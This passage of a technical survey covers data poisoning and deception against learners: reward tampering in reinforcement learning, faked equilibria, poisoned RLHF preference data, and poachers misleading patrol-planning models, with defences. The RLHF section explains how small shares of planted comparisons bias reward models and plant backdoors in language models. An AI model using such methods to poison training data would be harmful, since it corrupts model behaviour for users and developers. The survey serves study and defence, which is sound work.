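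If the largest $\epsilon$ is positive, an attacker who knows the problem can mislead any learner whose average loss would otherwise shrink to zero, and the total tampering required grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If it is zero or negative, at least one standard learner withstands every attack limited to that rate of tampering, even without special defences.

An invented example with a single step shows how a problem can resist attack. A shop's learner chooses between discounts of 0%, 10% and 20%, which actually earn £3, £2 and £1 per visitor. It assumes that profit changes with the discount along a straight line. An attacker who wants it to choose the 20% discount can leave that profit at £1 and make the others look like £0.80 and £0.90. But an attacker who wants the 10% discount can't succeed with only a little tampering, because the middle of a straight line is never higher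 than both ends. One of the other discounts will always look at least as good, so the learner will keep trying it and the attacker will have to keep altering the profits it sees.

A learner that estimated the three profits separately would lose this protection. The shop's resistance to one target is also a poor measure of how much money it could lose. An attacker cannot impose the 10% discount, which would cost the shop £1 per visitor, but can impose the 20% discount, which costs it £2. To assess its risk with the test, a shop would need to run it on the policies that would lose it the most money.

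Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks. In one, the attacker wanted a running robot to run backwards. The tasks are not linear, so the researchers trained a network to find features that made them approximately linear. The same task came out as vulnerable in some training runs and resistant in others, so the test's result applies to the learned features, not to the task itself. For each task, the researchers collected 100 versions classed as vulnerable and 100 classed as resistant. The test usually predicted the outcome correctly. The attacker succeeded in 97–100% of the versions classed as vulnerable and failed in 88–93% of those classed as resistant.

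An attacker who doesn't know the problem has to estimate it first. The researchers give an attack for this case in which, under several further conditions, the total amount of poisoning grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, where $T$ is the number of episodes. That is much faster than logarithmic growth, but the average amount per episode still shrinks towards zero.

### False equilibria

When two learners play against each other, the best move for each depends on what the other does. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, consider two players who learn from records of past games, and an attacker who alters the recorded rewards so that both adopt an equilibrium of the attacker's choosing. The attacker is not one of the players. (A player can also mislead an opponent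 through its own moves, which the next section covers.)

The games are zero-sum, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. A game may have several equilibria, and the players might settle on the wrong one, so the attacker has to make the target the only one. Let $R(a_1, a_2)$ be the first player's average reward when the players choose $a_1$ and $a_2$. The target pair $(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ is the only equilibrium if, for some positive margin $\iota$ and all other moves,

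$$R(a_1, \pi_2) + \iota \;\le\; R(\pi_1, \pi_2) \;\le\; R(\pi_1, a_2) - \iota$$

Either player would lose at least $\iota$ by switching. These conditions and the total size of the alterations can be written in linear form, so a linear program can find the attack that alters the least.

Wu and colleagues give an example with five recorded games of rock-paper-scissors. The attacker wants both players to always choose rock. The table shows the first player's rewards.

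| First player | Second player | Recorded reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | 0 | 0 |
| Rock | Paper | −1 | 0.01 |
| Rock | Scissors | 1 | 1 |
| Paper | Rock | 1 | −0.01 |
| Scissors | Rock | −1 | −1 |

Two changes of 1.01 each, 2.02 in total, are enough. In the altered records, paper narrowly loses to rock, so neither player has a reason to switch.

The harm here depends on the opponent. If both players always choose rock, every game is a draw and each scores 0, which is also their average score in the real equilibrium, where they choose all three moves equally often. So neither does worse for having learned something badly wrong about the game. But an opponent who knows the true rules can beat either of them every time by playing paper.

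In a zero-sum game the players' gains and losses also cancel out, so the sum of their utilities cannot show harm, which has to be measured for each party separately. The attacker may also have an interest that neither player shares. Wu and colleagues mention penalty kicks in football, where someone poisoning the data might want more goals or fewer.

The same method works for Markov games, in which the players' moves determine which game they play next. However, the learners' uncertainty about the rewards must be small enough for the attacker to overcome, and the researchers' condition for guaranteed success becomes stricter as the game gets longer. An attacker also generally can't install an equilibrium in which players randomize, because a tiny change in the estimated rewards would alter the probabilities.

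### Poisoned preferences

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. An attacker who plants false comparisons therefore poisons the data that determines the rewards.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added comparisons that favoured answers praising or criticizing a particular company or group. The planted comparisons made up 1% of one dataset and about 5% of another. The reward models were as accurate as before on clean comparisons (about 72%), but on average, in almost 90% of cases, they scored the attacker's answers higher than the ones people had chosen. The researchers counted the language model's behaviour as changed if the share of its answers with the attacker's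 message increased and reached at least 10% after three rounds of training. This happened in 18 of 24 cases.

In the other cases, corrupting the reward model was not enough. With one exception, the attack worked only when the reward model preferred the attacker's answers at least 82.8% of the time. The language model also had to produce such answers occasionally, because a reward model can reinforce only what the language model already produces. To make such answers more likely, the attacker had poisoned the examples used in an earlier stage of training.

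Other studies suggest a similar difference between the two stages. *SAFER* (2025) cites work in which flipping 0.3% of the preference labels could manipulate reward models. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports that an attacker needs to poison at least 4% of the data to plant a backdoor in a language model trained with PPO, a common method that uses a reward model. The attacker needs to poison only 0.5% with DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. These studies had different aims and used different models, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

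Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove a lower limit on the number of labels an attacker must flip in a simplified version of DPO. The limit is proportional to how strongly the clean data pull the model away from the attacker's target. Adding clean comparisons usually strengthens that pull, so it should make this attack harder. But *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) reports that defences against attackers with a specific target are still scarce.

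Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest taking the reward model's data from a different source than the language model's other training examples. When they used a clean reward model to choose among a poisoned language model's answers, it picked few that carried the attacker's message, unless most of the answers carried it. They acknowledge that counting such answers doesn't measure harm, which depends on whether the answers persuade readers.

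## Misleading a defender who learns from past attacks

The attacker who altered the rock-paper-scissors records was an outsider with access to the data. A player can poison the data without that access by changing their moves while an opponent is learning from them. For example, a poacher might set snares in one place to draw rangers away from another.

Filters are of little use against this kind of poisoning because they detect false or unusual records. These snares were real, the rangers recorded them correctly, and a poacher with different aims might have set the same ones without trying to deceive anyone.

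### Security games

Researchers use security games to study this problem. In these games, a defender protects each target $i$ with probability $x_i$, called its coverage. The attacker can learn these probabilities by watching the guards, but cannot tell where the guards will be on a particular day. As before, $U^d_i$ and $U^a_i$ are the defender's and the attacker's expected utilities from an attack on target $i$.

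The defender commits to the plan that gives it the best outcome, given that the attacker will respond by choosing the target most rewarding to the attacker. If several targets are equally rewarding, researchers usually assume that the attacker picks the one the defender would prefer. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, justify this by noting that the defender can make that target slightly more attractive than the others by reducing its coverage by a tiny amount.

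Security agencies and parks have used such models. Kinsey describes ARMOR, which plans security at Los Angeles International Airport, and PROTECT, which plans US Coast Guard patrols of ports. PAWS, used in parks in Uganda and Malaysia, divides a park into squares, values each square by its animal density, and learns from past records how poachers behave. A later method that also accounted for uncertainty in its predictions increased detection of poaching by 30%. A defender who refused to learn from past attacks for fear of deception could therefore give up a lot.

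### A poacher who pretends to want rhinos

In an invented example, a park has one patrol to protect rhinos in a valley and antelope on a plain. If the poacher goes where the patrol is, he gains nothing and the park loses nothing. Otherwise, the park loses 10 if he goes to the valley and 1 if he goes to the plain. The poacher sells meat and has no buyer for rhino horn, so he gains 1 in the valley and 3 on the plain.

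Suppose first that the park knows this. If the patrol spends 25% of its time in the valley and 75% on the plain, the poacher's expected gain is 0.75 in either place. If the patrol spends slightly more time in the valley, he prefers the plain, where the park's expected loss is only about 0.25.

Suppose the park has to learn what the poacher wants by trying different patrols and seeing where he goes. He always behaves as if he would gain 9 in the valley and 1 on the plain. When the patrol splits its time evenly, for instance, he goes to the valley, although he would do better on the plain. The park concludes that it has to spend 90% of its time in the valley to make the two places equally attractive to him. Once it starts doing so, he goes to the plain.

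| | Honest poacher | Deceptive poacher |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol's time in the valley | 25% | 90% |
| Where the park expects him to go | Plain | Plain |
| Where he goes | Plain | Plain |
| Park's expected loss | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| Poacher's expected gain | 0.75 | 2.7 |

The deception increases the park's loss by 0.65 per trip and more than triples the poacher's gain. Each trip he stages while the patrol splits its time evenly lowers his expected gain by 1, but he gains an extra 1.95 on every later trip. The staged trips also harm the park directly, because each one puts rhinos at risk and raises the park's expected loss from 0.5 to 5.

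### Why the predictions stay accurate

The park correctly predicts all of the poacher's later trips. He doesn't have to keep pretending, because the plain really is the best place for him when the patrol is usually in the valley. A tester who compared the park's predictions with its new records would find 100% accuracy, the same as if the poacher had been honest.

The park's model is wrong only about what he would do under other plans. If the patrol spent between 25% and 90% of its time in the valley, the model would predict a trip to the valley, but he would prefer the plain. The park could discover the error by trying such a plan, but it has a strong reason not to, because its model predicts that under an even split he would go to the valley and the park would lose 5 per trip. If the park tried anyway, he could go to the valley again to protect the deception. As Gan and colleagues point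 out, nobody can tell a consistent liar from an attacker who really has the payoffs the liar pretends to have.

Machine learning researchers use the term performative prediction for predictions that change the outcomes they predict, such as a traffic forecast that sends drivers to a different road. Write $D(\theta)$ for the data that appear once people act on a model $\theta$. The model's average loss is then

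$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z, \theta)\right]$$

so the choice of model affects both the predictions and the data used to check them. If $\ell$ counts wrong predictions, the park's false model scores 0, and no other model can do better. Retraining it on the new records gives the park no reason to change it, which makes it what researchers call performatively stable. But if $\ell$ is the park's loss, the false model scores 0.9 and the true one 0.25.

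The guarantee that small prediction errors mean a small decision loss therefore fails here.

### How far a lie can go

The poacher can do slightly better by pretending that the valley is worth 10 to him instead of 9. His pretended gains then equal the park's losses, so the game looks zero-sum. The patrol spends 10/11 of its time in the valley, the park loses 0.91 wherever he goes, and he gains 2.73 on the plain.

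A claim of 11 would be too high. The patrol would spend 11/12 of its time in the valley, and the park would then lose less from a trip there (0.83) than from a trip to the plain (0.92). The park would therefore adjust its plan slightly to draw him to the valley. He would have to go there to keep up the pretense, and would gain only 0.08.

The plan with 10/11 of the time in the valley is the park's maximin strategy, the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. Nguyen and Xu (2019), in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, proved that an attacker who can imitate any payoffs does best by leading the defender to this strategy, whatever the attacker really wants. The attacker wants as little coverage as possible on the target they mean to attack. But if an attack there would hurt the defender more than an attack on some other guarded target, the defender would move coverage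 from that other target to this one. This limits how far the attacker can draw the guards away, and the maximin strategy is at that limit.

In one example, one guard protects three targets. If the attacker is honest, the guard spends a third of the time at each target, the attacker chooses the third target, and both sides have an expected utility of 1/3. A deceptive attacker can get the guard to abandon the third target, which raises the attacker's utility to 1 and lowers the defender's to 0.

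Gan and colleagues reached the same result. They concluded that a defender who learns from a deceptive attacker ends up with a plan that required no learning, because a defender can work out the maximin strategy from their own payoffs alone. In the park, the deception therefore removes the benefit of having data but, apart from the harm done by the staged trips, leaves the park no worse off than if it had no data.

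These results depend on the type of game. Nguyen and Xu show that in a zero-sum game the attacker gains nothing by lying about payoffs, since the truth already leads to the maximin strategy. The theorem also relies on the structure of security games, as they show with a counterexample. Two people want to go out together, and the one who chooses first prefers the opera while the other prefers basketball. The second person does best by pretending to want basketball so much that they would go alone. The first person then chooses basketball too, which is not their maximin strategy. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) and *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) study deception by the follower, who moves second, in Stackelberg games more broadly.

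The deception also works only if the defender believes it. Nguyen and Xu simulated attackers who could misstate each payoff only within a narrow range, or only for some targets, and averaged each result over 250 games. Attackers still gained from lying and defenders still lost. The gains and losses both grew as the range widened or the attacker could lie about more targets.

Gan and colleagues found that the defender's loss from deception can be very small. They generated random lists of possible attackers, typically 100 for a game with 50 targets and 10 guards, and let each attacker imitate any other on the list. A defender who ignored the possibility of deception did almost as well as if every attacker had been honest, presumably because few of the others were worth imitating. But when the researchers added to the list one attacker whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's,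 the loss became large. Park managers who know that nobody nearby can sell rhino horn might rule out a poacher who wants rhinos. But an attacker who wants whatever the defender values most is generally plausible, so defenders may often be unable to rule one out.

### Attackers who make mistakes

All of this assumes the attacker always picks the best target. In the honest version of the park, the patrol leaves the poacher almost indifferent between the two places and relies on him to choose the plain. If he chose the valley, the park would lose 7.5 instead of 0.25. If he went to each place half the time, it would lose 3.9 on average.

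Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, study this problem for defenders who place decoys in computer networks. The standard solution often leaves several targets equally attractive and assumes the attacker will choose the one that suits the defender, but an attacker who is even slightly random will attack all of them. In their two games, the standard analysis overstated the defender's utility by about half a point with five tied targets and about 17 points with nine. Moving a tiny amount of coverage does not solve this, because a slightly random attacker will hardly notice the difference.

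Many defenders therefore use a model called quantal response, in which attackers choose better targets more often but not always. PROTECT uses it, and PAWS uses a variant. The probability of an attack on target $i$ is

$$q_i(x; \lambda) = \frac{e^{\lambda U^a_i(x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda U^a_j(x_j)}}$$

The rationality parameter $\lambda$ controls how closely attackers follow their own interests. When $\lambda$ is 0, they choose targets at random, and as $\lambda$ grows, they come closer to always choosing the best target.

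The defender estimates $\lambda$ from past attacks by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the records most probable. If the defender used plan $x^m$ in period $m$ and recorded $z^m_i$ attacks on target $i$, the estimate is

$$\lambda^{\text{learnt}} = \arg\max_\lambda \sum_m \sum_i z^m_i \log q_i(x^m; \lambda)$$

The defender then chooses the plan that would be best against attackers with that $\lambda$:

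$$x^* = \arg\max_x \sum_i q_i(x; \lambda^{\text{learnt}}) \, U^d_i(x_i)$$

This is a two-stage learner. An error in $\lambda$, the estimate of the attacker's rationality, need not be disastrous. Rahman and colleagues tested 144 scenarios in which the defender had misjudged the attacker's rationality, and plans based on quantal response did better than the standard solution in all of them. But the researchers chose those errors, whereas a deceptive attacker would look for the error that helps them most.

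### One deceiver among many

Rangers who find a snare usually can't tell who set it, so they fit one model to all the poachers together. Nguyen, Sinha and He (2020), in *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games*, consider a group of attackers with the same payoffs, which the defender knows. Most make mistakes and don't try to deceive the defender. One is perfectly rational and chooses their attacks during the learning period to distort the defender's estimate of $\lambda$. This attacker's share of the attacks is the attack budget.

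Butler and colleagues worked out exactly which values of $\lambda$ such an attacker can make the defender learn. Their proof starts from the fact that, at the maximum likelihood estimate of $\lambda$, the attacker's average expected utility over the recorded attacks equals the average that the model predicts. The utility of each attack is calculated under the coverage at the time. The predicted average rises with $\lambda$, because more rational attackers choose better targets. The deceiver can therefore make the estimate as high as possible by always attacking the best target, and as low as possible by always attacking the worst one.

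Let $f$ be the number of deceptive attacks per honest attack, $n^m$ the number of honest attacks in period $m$, and $\bar U(x; \lambda)$ the average utility of attackers with rationality $\lambda$. The highest value that the deceiver can induce is the only solution of

$$\sum_m n^m \left[ \bar U(x^m; \lambda^{\text{true}}) + f \, U^{\text{best}}_m - (1+f) \, \bar U(x^m; \lambda^{\text{max}}) \right] = 0$$

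where $U^{\text{best}}_m$ is the utility of the best target in period $m$. Replacing it with the utility of the worst target gives the lowest value, $\lambda^{\text{min}}$. The deceiver can induce anything between the two by mixing attacks, and nothing outside them. The theorem assumes that there are enough honest attacks for their observed shares to match the model's probabilities.

The park example applies here too, with the same payoffs. This time the rangers know the payoffs but not $\lambda$, which is 1 for the ordinary poachers. During the learning period the patrol splits its time evenly, so a trip is worth 0.5 to a poacher in the valley and 1.5 on the plain. Quantal response depends only on the difference between these values, so they can be treated as 0 and 1. Out of 100 honest trips, about 73 are to the plain and 27 to the valley, for an average utility of 0.73. The deceiver adds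 25 trips, one for every four honest ones.

If he makes all 25 to the plain, the average rises to 98/125, or 0.78, and the rangers estimate $\lambda$ as $\ln(98/27)$, about 1.29. If he makes them all to the valley, the average falls to 73/125, or 0.58, and the estimate is $\ln(73/52)$, about 0.34. He can lower the estimate more than he can raise it because most honest poachers already choose the better place.

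A low $\lambda$ helps the deceiver because it leads the rangers to think that poachers choose almost at random and that many will go to the valley however well it is guarded. The rangers therefore concentrate on the rhinos. The table compares the plans that the two estimates lead to. The park's loss is an average over the deceiver, who always goes to the plain once the plan is fixed, and the ordinary poachers, who make four trips for each of his.

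| Deceiver's trips during learning | Estimated λ | Patrol's time in the valley | Deceiver's later gain per trip | Park's later loss per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the plain (honest) | 1.29 | 79% | 2.37 | 0.90 |
| To the valley (deceptive) | 0.34 | 100% | 3.00 | 0.96 |

A park that ignored its records and used the maximin strategy would lose 0.91 per trip. Honest data reduce that loss slightly, but the poisoned data lead to a larger loss than using no data. In the earlier case, a single poacher who kept up the same pretense could at worst push the park back to the maximin strategy.

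The deception also raises accuracy. The rangers' best guess for any trip is the plain, which is right 92% of the time after honest learning and 96% of the time after deception, because more poachers go to the plain when nobody is guarding it. But the predicted probabilities are less accurate after deception. The poisoned model predicts that only about 73% of trips will be to the plain, so rangers who compared this with the actual 96% would see that something was wrong. They could therefore detect this deception by using a proper scoring rule instead of the share of correct predictions.

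### Finding the best deception

With many targets and several periods, the deceiver has to decide how many times to attack each target in each period. Like the attacks on data-based decisions that Kinsey and colleagues studied, this involves three nested problems, and Nguyen, Sinha and He also follow the gradient:

$$\frac{dU^a}{dz} = \frac{dU^a}{dx^*} \cdot \frac{dx^*}{d\lambda} \cdot \frac{d\lambda}{dz}$$

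The middle factor, the effect of the estimate on the plan, makes sense only if each $\lambda$ leads to a single best plan, and the paper proves that it does. The deceiver's choice of target jumps when another target becomes better, so the paper replaces this choice with one that changes smoothly, quantal response at a very high $\lambda$.

They tested the method on randomly generated games with 20, 40 or 60 targets. The defender learned from five random plans, with 50 honest attacks against each, and the deceiver's share of all attacks ranged from 10% to 90%. Each result averaged more than 3,000 games. As in the park, the deceiver usually drove the estimate of $\lambda$ very low. The deceiver's utility rose well above what honest attacks would have earned, the defender's fell, and both effects grew quickly with the deceiver's share. Deception worked best when the other attackers chose almost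 at random, because their attacks then did less to counteract the deceiver's.

Nguyen, Sinha and He also compare their work with adversarial learning, where they say prediction accuracy is "the main measure" of an attack. This describes the poisoning literature better than the later claim by Butler and colleagues that accuracy is the end goal. Nguyen, Sinha and He report utilities and estimates of $\lambda$, but not the accuracy of the defender's predictions. Their results therefore show that deception harms the defender, but not whether checking accuracy would have revealed the deception.

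Their deceiver maximizes utility only in the period after the defender has made a plan. This leaves out the utility he loses while carrying out the deception, which can be large. In the park, he gives up 1 in expected gain on each of the 25 staged trips and later gains an extra 0.63 per trip, so he needs about 40 later trips to break even. Counting only the later period also leaves out most of the harm to the park. The park loses about 112 more from the staged trips than it would have from honest ones, and the bad plan adds only 0.06 to its loss per later trip.

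### Deceiving a defender who keeps learning

In practice, rangers and poachers meet repeatedly, and the rangers update their model as new records come in. Nguyen and Sinha (2023), in *Behavioral Learning in Security Games*, study an attacker who tries to maximize total utility over four or eight rounds. In each round, the defender refits the model to all past attacks and makes a new plan, and the attacker then launches up to 50 attacks. A deceptive attack lowers the attacker's utility in the current round, and its benefit comes in later rounds. The data includes no honest attackers, so the deceptive attacker controls all of it.

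To find the best sequence of attacks, Nguyen and Sinha differentiate through the steps the defender takes to fit the model and choose the plan. An attack in the first round affects the plan for the second, which becomes part of the data for the third, so they have to calculate the effects round by round.

The results are averages over 60 random games in which the defender could guard half of the targets. The attacker planned for a defender who used quantal response, but the defender sometimes used one of two more complex models, SUQR and SHARP. The table gives the attacker's average utility per round in games with 12 targets and four rounds.

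| Attacker's behaviour | Defender's model | Attacker's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | None (standard solution) | 0.03 |
| Deceptive | Quantal response | 1.03 |
| Deceptive | SUQR | 0.41 |
| Deceptive | SHARP | 0.20 |

The attacker did best when they knew the defender's model, but deception usually helped even when they assumed the wrong one. The main exception was an attacker who planned for SHARP, the most complex model, when the defender was using quantal response. In games with 12 targets, that attacker did worse than an honest one. Nguyen and Sinha therefore suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the defender's model should assume a simple one.

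The honest case is not quite the right baseline for this comparison, because the defender in it doesn't learn at all but uses the standard solution for a perfectly rational attacker. Some of the difference may therefore come from the defender's use of an unsuitable model, which could have done harm even without deception. For quantal response this effect is probably small, because a defender learning from an honest and perfectly rational attacker would estimate a very high $\lambda$ and choose a plan close to the standard solution.

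The attacker gained less per round over eight rounds than over four because they had to keep making sacrifices to deceive the defender, and because later attacks had less influence on a model that already had a long record of attacks to learn from. *The Art of Manipulation* (2022), an earlier version of the work, also includes games in which the defender could guard only 30% of the targets. The attacker gained less from deception in those games, since a defender with few guards has less room to assign them badly.

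All of these experiments use simulated attackers in generated games. To mislead rangers, a real poacher would have to know that they were learning from his snares, have some idea of how their model works, and be patient enough to give up good hunting for a while. An organised gang might do this, but someone who needs food this week probably would not.

A defender can also learn without assuming that attackers follow a fixed pattern. In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one attacks change arbitrarily from round to round, even in response to the defender's past plans. Their algorithms keep the defender's expected regret over $T$ rounds to the order of $\sqrt{T}$, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. This holds even when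 the defender sees only the combined result of all the attacks in each round. The paper also proves that no algorithm can improve on this in general by more than a constant factor.

This guarantee protects a defender against attackers who change, but not against one who consistently pretends to be another type. In the model, each attacker chooses the best targets for their type. A poacher who always acts as if rhinos were worth 9 to him therefore counts as a poacher who wants rhinos, and the best plan against that type is to spend 90% of the time in the valley. A park that follows this plan has almost no regret, although it loses 0.65 more per trip than if it knew what he wanted.

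## Defences judged by the defender's utility

Rangers can't filter out a deceptive poacher's snares, but they may still be able to find a patrol plan that works well, even if they never learn exactly how the other poachers behave.

### Working back from a poisoned estimate

Butler and colleagues designed a defence of this kind for the case of one deceiver among many honest attackers. The defender has fitted a single rationality parameter, λ, to everyone's attacks and knows what share of them the deceiver made. The defender first works out which true values of λ could have produced the poisoned estimate.

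For any guess at the true value, the defender can solve the deceiver's problem to find the estimate the deceiver would have produced. Butler and colleagues prove that this estimate never falls as the true value rises, so the defender can use binary search. The defender guesses the midpoint of the possible range, discards the upper half if the resulting estimate is too high or the lower half if it is too low, and repeats. Separate searches find the highest and lowest true values that fit.

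In the previous section's example, rangers recorded 125 trips, 25 of them by the deceiver, and estimated λ at 0.34. If they assume that he pushed the estimate as low as he could, they can find the true λ by trial and error. If the true λ were 1.5, he could have lowered the estimate only to 0.64, so 1.5 is too high. If it were 0.75, he would have lowered the estimate to 0.17, so 0.75 is too low. After a few more guesses, the rangers arrive at the correct value, 1.

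Often several true values fit the estimate the defender learns. If a deceiver prefers one estimate and can produce it from many true values, the defender learns that same estimate in every case. If the poacher had been aiming for exactly 0.34, any true value from 0 to 1 would fit.

The defender then chooses the plan that does best in the worst case over this range. If $f$ is the number of deceptive attacks per honest attack and $j$ is the deceiver's best target, the plan solves

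$$\max_x \left[\, f\, U^d_j(x_j) + \min_{\lambda \in [\lambda_{\min}, \lambda_{\max}]} \sum_i q_i(x;\lambda)\, U^d_i(x_i) \right]$$

The first term covers the deceiver, who no longer has a reason to pretend once the plan is fixed. The second covers the honest attackers, using the λ in the range that is worst for the defender. The defender solves this problem once for each target that the deceiver might prefer and keeps the best plan. The table shows the results for the park, where the true λ is 1.

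| What the rangers believe about λ | Patrol's time in the valley | Deceiver's gain per trip | Park's loss per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is 0.34 (no defence) | 100% | 3.00 | 0.962 |
| It is between 0 and 1 | 91% | 2.73 | 0.909 |
| It is 1 | 83% | 2.49 | 0.892 |

The rangers in the second row avoid most of the damage even though they don't know whether ordinary poachers choose at random or fairly sensibly. Their range for λ is so wide that their plan is the maximin strategy. A narrower range lets them improve on it. If the range contains the true λ and the rangers are right about the deceiver's share, the plan can't do worse than the maximin strategy guarantees, because the rangers would have chosen that strategy if it had scored higher.

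The method must also account for chance, since a few dozen attacks may not match the model's probabilities. Butler and colleagues divide the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per target, ordered by the target's value to the attacker. Each segment is as long as the probability of an attack on that target, and a random number selects the target whose segment contains it. If λ rises while the random number stays fixed, the number selects either the same target or one the attacker values more, so binary search still works. The defender doesn't know which random numbers produced the real attacks, so they repeat the search with ten sets of random numbers and use a range that covers all the results.

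Recovering the attackers' true preferences is much harder. Shi, Procaccia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Planning in the Feature Deception Problem*, study a defender who disguises computers on a network and learns which features attract attackers. They prove that the defender can learn these preferences to within a factor of $1 + 3\varepsilon$ if the attacker has altered no more than a share

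$$\gamma \le \frac{\varepsilon \rho}{4 \alpha m}$$

of the data for each arrangement of features. Here $m$ is the number of features, $\rho$ is the smallest probability of attack on any computer, and $\alpha$ depends on which disguises the defender tried. With ten features, $\rho$ at 5%, $\alpha$ at 1 and an error of up to 30%, the attacker may alter only about one record in 8,000. Butler and colleagues ran some of their experiments with deceivers who made 30% of the attacks. The two settings differ, but a defender who wants only a good plan can evidently tolerate far more bad data than one who wants a correct model.

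### Results in simulated games

In the experiments, the defender learned from 50 honest attacks against each of five training strategies. Butler and colleagues averaged every data point over more than 200 generated games, mostly with 20 targets and enough guards to cover a fifth of them.

Without the defence, the defender's utility fell exponentially as the deceiver's share of the attacks grew. The defence made this decline far more gradual, even though the range of possible λ widened. The deceiver gained much less, and his utility fell as his share grew because the defender knew the share and planned increasingly for a perfectly rational attacker. All the differences in utility were statistically significant.

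The search for the range was slow because it had to solve the deceiver's whole problem for every guess. Its running time grew in proportion to the number of targets and reached the researchers' 100-minute limit in fairly small games. Choosing the plan afterwards took less than 10 minutes, even with 500 targets.

These comparisons are only with a defender who ignores deception, not with one who discards the data and plays the maximin strategy, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from learning and how much from caution. The researchers also rejected samples of honest attacks that differed too much from the expected numbers, which a defender can do with simulated attacks but not with real records.

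### When the correction goes wrong

The most doubtful assumption is that the defender knows the deceiver's share of the data. Rangers who can't tell who set a snare are unlikely to know what fraction of the snares came from one man. In the park example, suppose they believe he made 10% of the trips when he made 20%. They correct their estimate of λ only to about 0.6, still always send the patrol to the valley, and gain nothing from the defence.

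Suspicion can also hurt the defender if nobody is lying. Suppose the rational poacher honestly makes his 25 trips to the plain, so the rangers estimate λ at 1.29. If they still assume that he pushed the estimate as low as possible, they will conclude that λ is really about 3.9 and that the ordinary poachers hardly ever make mistakes. They will then cut the patrol's time in the valley to 51% and lose about 1.4 per trip, compared with 0.90 if they had trusted the data. The experiments always included a deceiver, so they don't measure this risk.

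The rangers could avoid this by assuming less about him. If they accept that his 25 trips could have been to anywhere, the range becomes 1 to 3.9, and the plan with the best worst case loses only 0.89. Against the deceiver, the same caution gives the 0.909 in the table instead of 0.892, which seems a small disadvantage.

Butler and colleagues also assume a single, perfectly rational deceiver who expects an ordinary learner and doesn't foresee the defence. They justify this lack of foresight with evidence that people in games usually reason only a step or two ahead. A criminal gang that had heard of the method could plan around it, though most poachers may not think that far ahead. These experiments, too, used only simulated attackers.

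### Committing to a policy in advance

Gan and colleagues assume the opposite, that the attacker knows exactly how the defender will respond. In their model, the defender commits to a policy, a rule that assigns a strategy to every set of payoffs it might learn. The attacker then decides which payoffs to imitate.

The poacher who sells meat can again pretend that the valley is worth 10 to him and the plain 1. The usual response makes the two places equally attractive to someone who really has those payoffs, so the liar can go to the plain without revealing that he lied. If the park instead commits to spending very slightly less time in the valley whenever it learns these payoffs, a real rhino poacher would prefer the valley. The liar then has to go there too, and he gains 0.09 per trip instead of 2.73. He would gain more, 0.75, by being honest. Against a real rhino poacher, the change makes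 almost no difference to the park, because it loses about 0.91 wherever he goes.

Deterring other lies hurts the park more. If the poacher pretends that both places are worth 3, the usual response is an even split. Tilting it slightly would send anyone who really had those payoffs to the valley, where the park loses 5 per trip instead of 0.5. To choose a good policy, the park has to weigh the harm from each lie against the harm from responding badly to honest attackers.

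To compare policies, Gan and colleagues could have used the defender's utility against the worst possible type of attacker. But no policy can beat the maximin strategy against an attacker whose interests are exactly opposed to the defender's, so even the naive policy would come out as the best available. They use a ratio instead:

$$\text{EoP}(\pi) = \min_{\theta} \frac{u^d\big(\pi(\beta_\theta)\big)}{\hat{u}(\theta)}$$

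They call this ratio the efficiency of the policy $\pi$. The numerator is the defender's utility when an attacker of type $\theta$ imitates whichever type $\beta_\theta$ suits him best, and the denominator is the defender's utility when the attacker is honest. An efficiency of 1 means that deception does not reduce the defender's utility.

Their algorithm tests whether a policy can reach a given efficiency. It sorts the possible attacker types by how well the defender does against them when they are honest, best first. For each type in turn, it finds the least coverage each target needs so that an attack there leaves the defender with enough utility and no earlier type would gain by imitating this one. It then works out which target the type would attack and sets the strategy accordingly. If the resulting policy falls short, no policy can reach that efficiency. Binary search finds the highest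 achievable efficiency. Every attacker does best under the final policy by being honest, and the running time is polynomial in the numbers of targets, guards and types.

The algorithm needs a finite list of attacker types. Where there isn't one, Gan and colleagues suggest keeping the usual strategy but randomizing which of several equally attractive targets the attacker is nudged towards, with a higher probability for targets where an attack hurts the defender less. Which target is chosen matters to an attacker who is lying about its type, but not to an honest one.

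In the random games, the optimal policy did much better than the naive one only when the list of types included an attacker whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's. In those cases, the optimal policy sometimes came close to an efficiency of 1, and the randomized version usually fell between the optimal and naive policies.

The ratio is an awkward measure, however, because it requires non-negative utilities, so the researchers have to shift the payoffs. If the park adds 10 to all its utilities, the naive policy's efficiency against the meat poacher is 9.09/9.75, or 93%. If it adds 100, the efficiency is over 99%, although the poacher does the same harm.

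To keep the model simple, Gan and colleagues also assume that the attacker keeps up his pretence after the defender has settled on a plan. Otherwise, a meat poacher who had claimed to want rhinos could go to the plain and gain about 2.7, revealing that he had lied. The assumption might be reasonable where the rangers would quickly notice and change the patrol, but not where the poacher plans one big raid.

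### Rewarding an attacker for being rational

In *Decoding the Imitation Security Game*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues apply the same idea to a single attacker who misrepresents λ instead of his payoffs. He keeps behaving according to the λ he has chosen to imitate.

In their example, a defender with one guard has two targets. The table gives the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second.

| Guard's position | Attack on target 1 | Attack on target 2 |
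|---|---|---|
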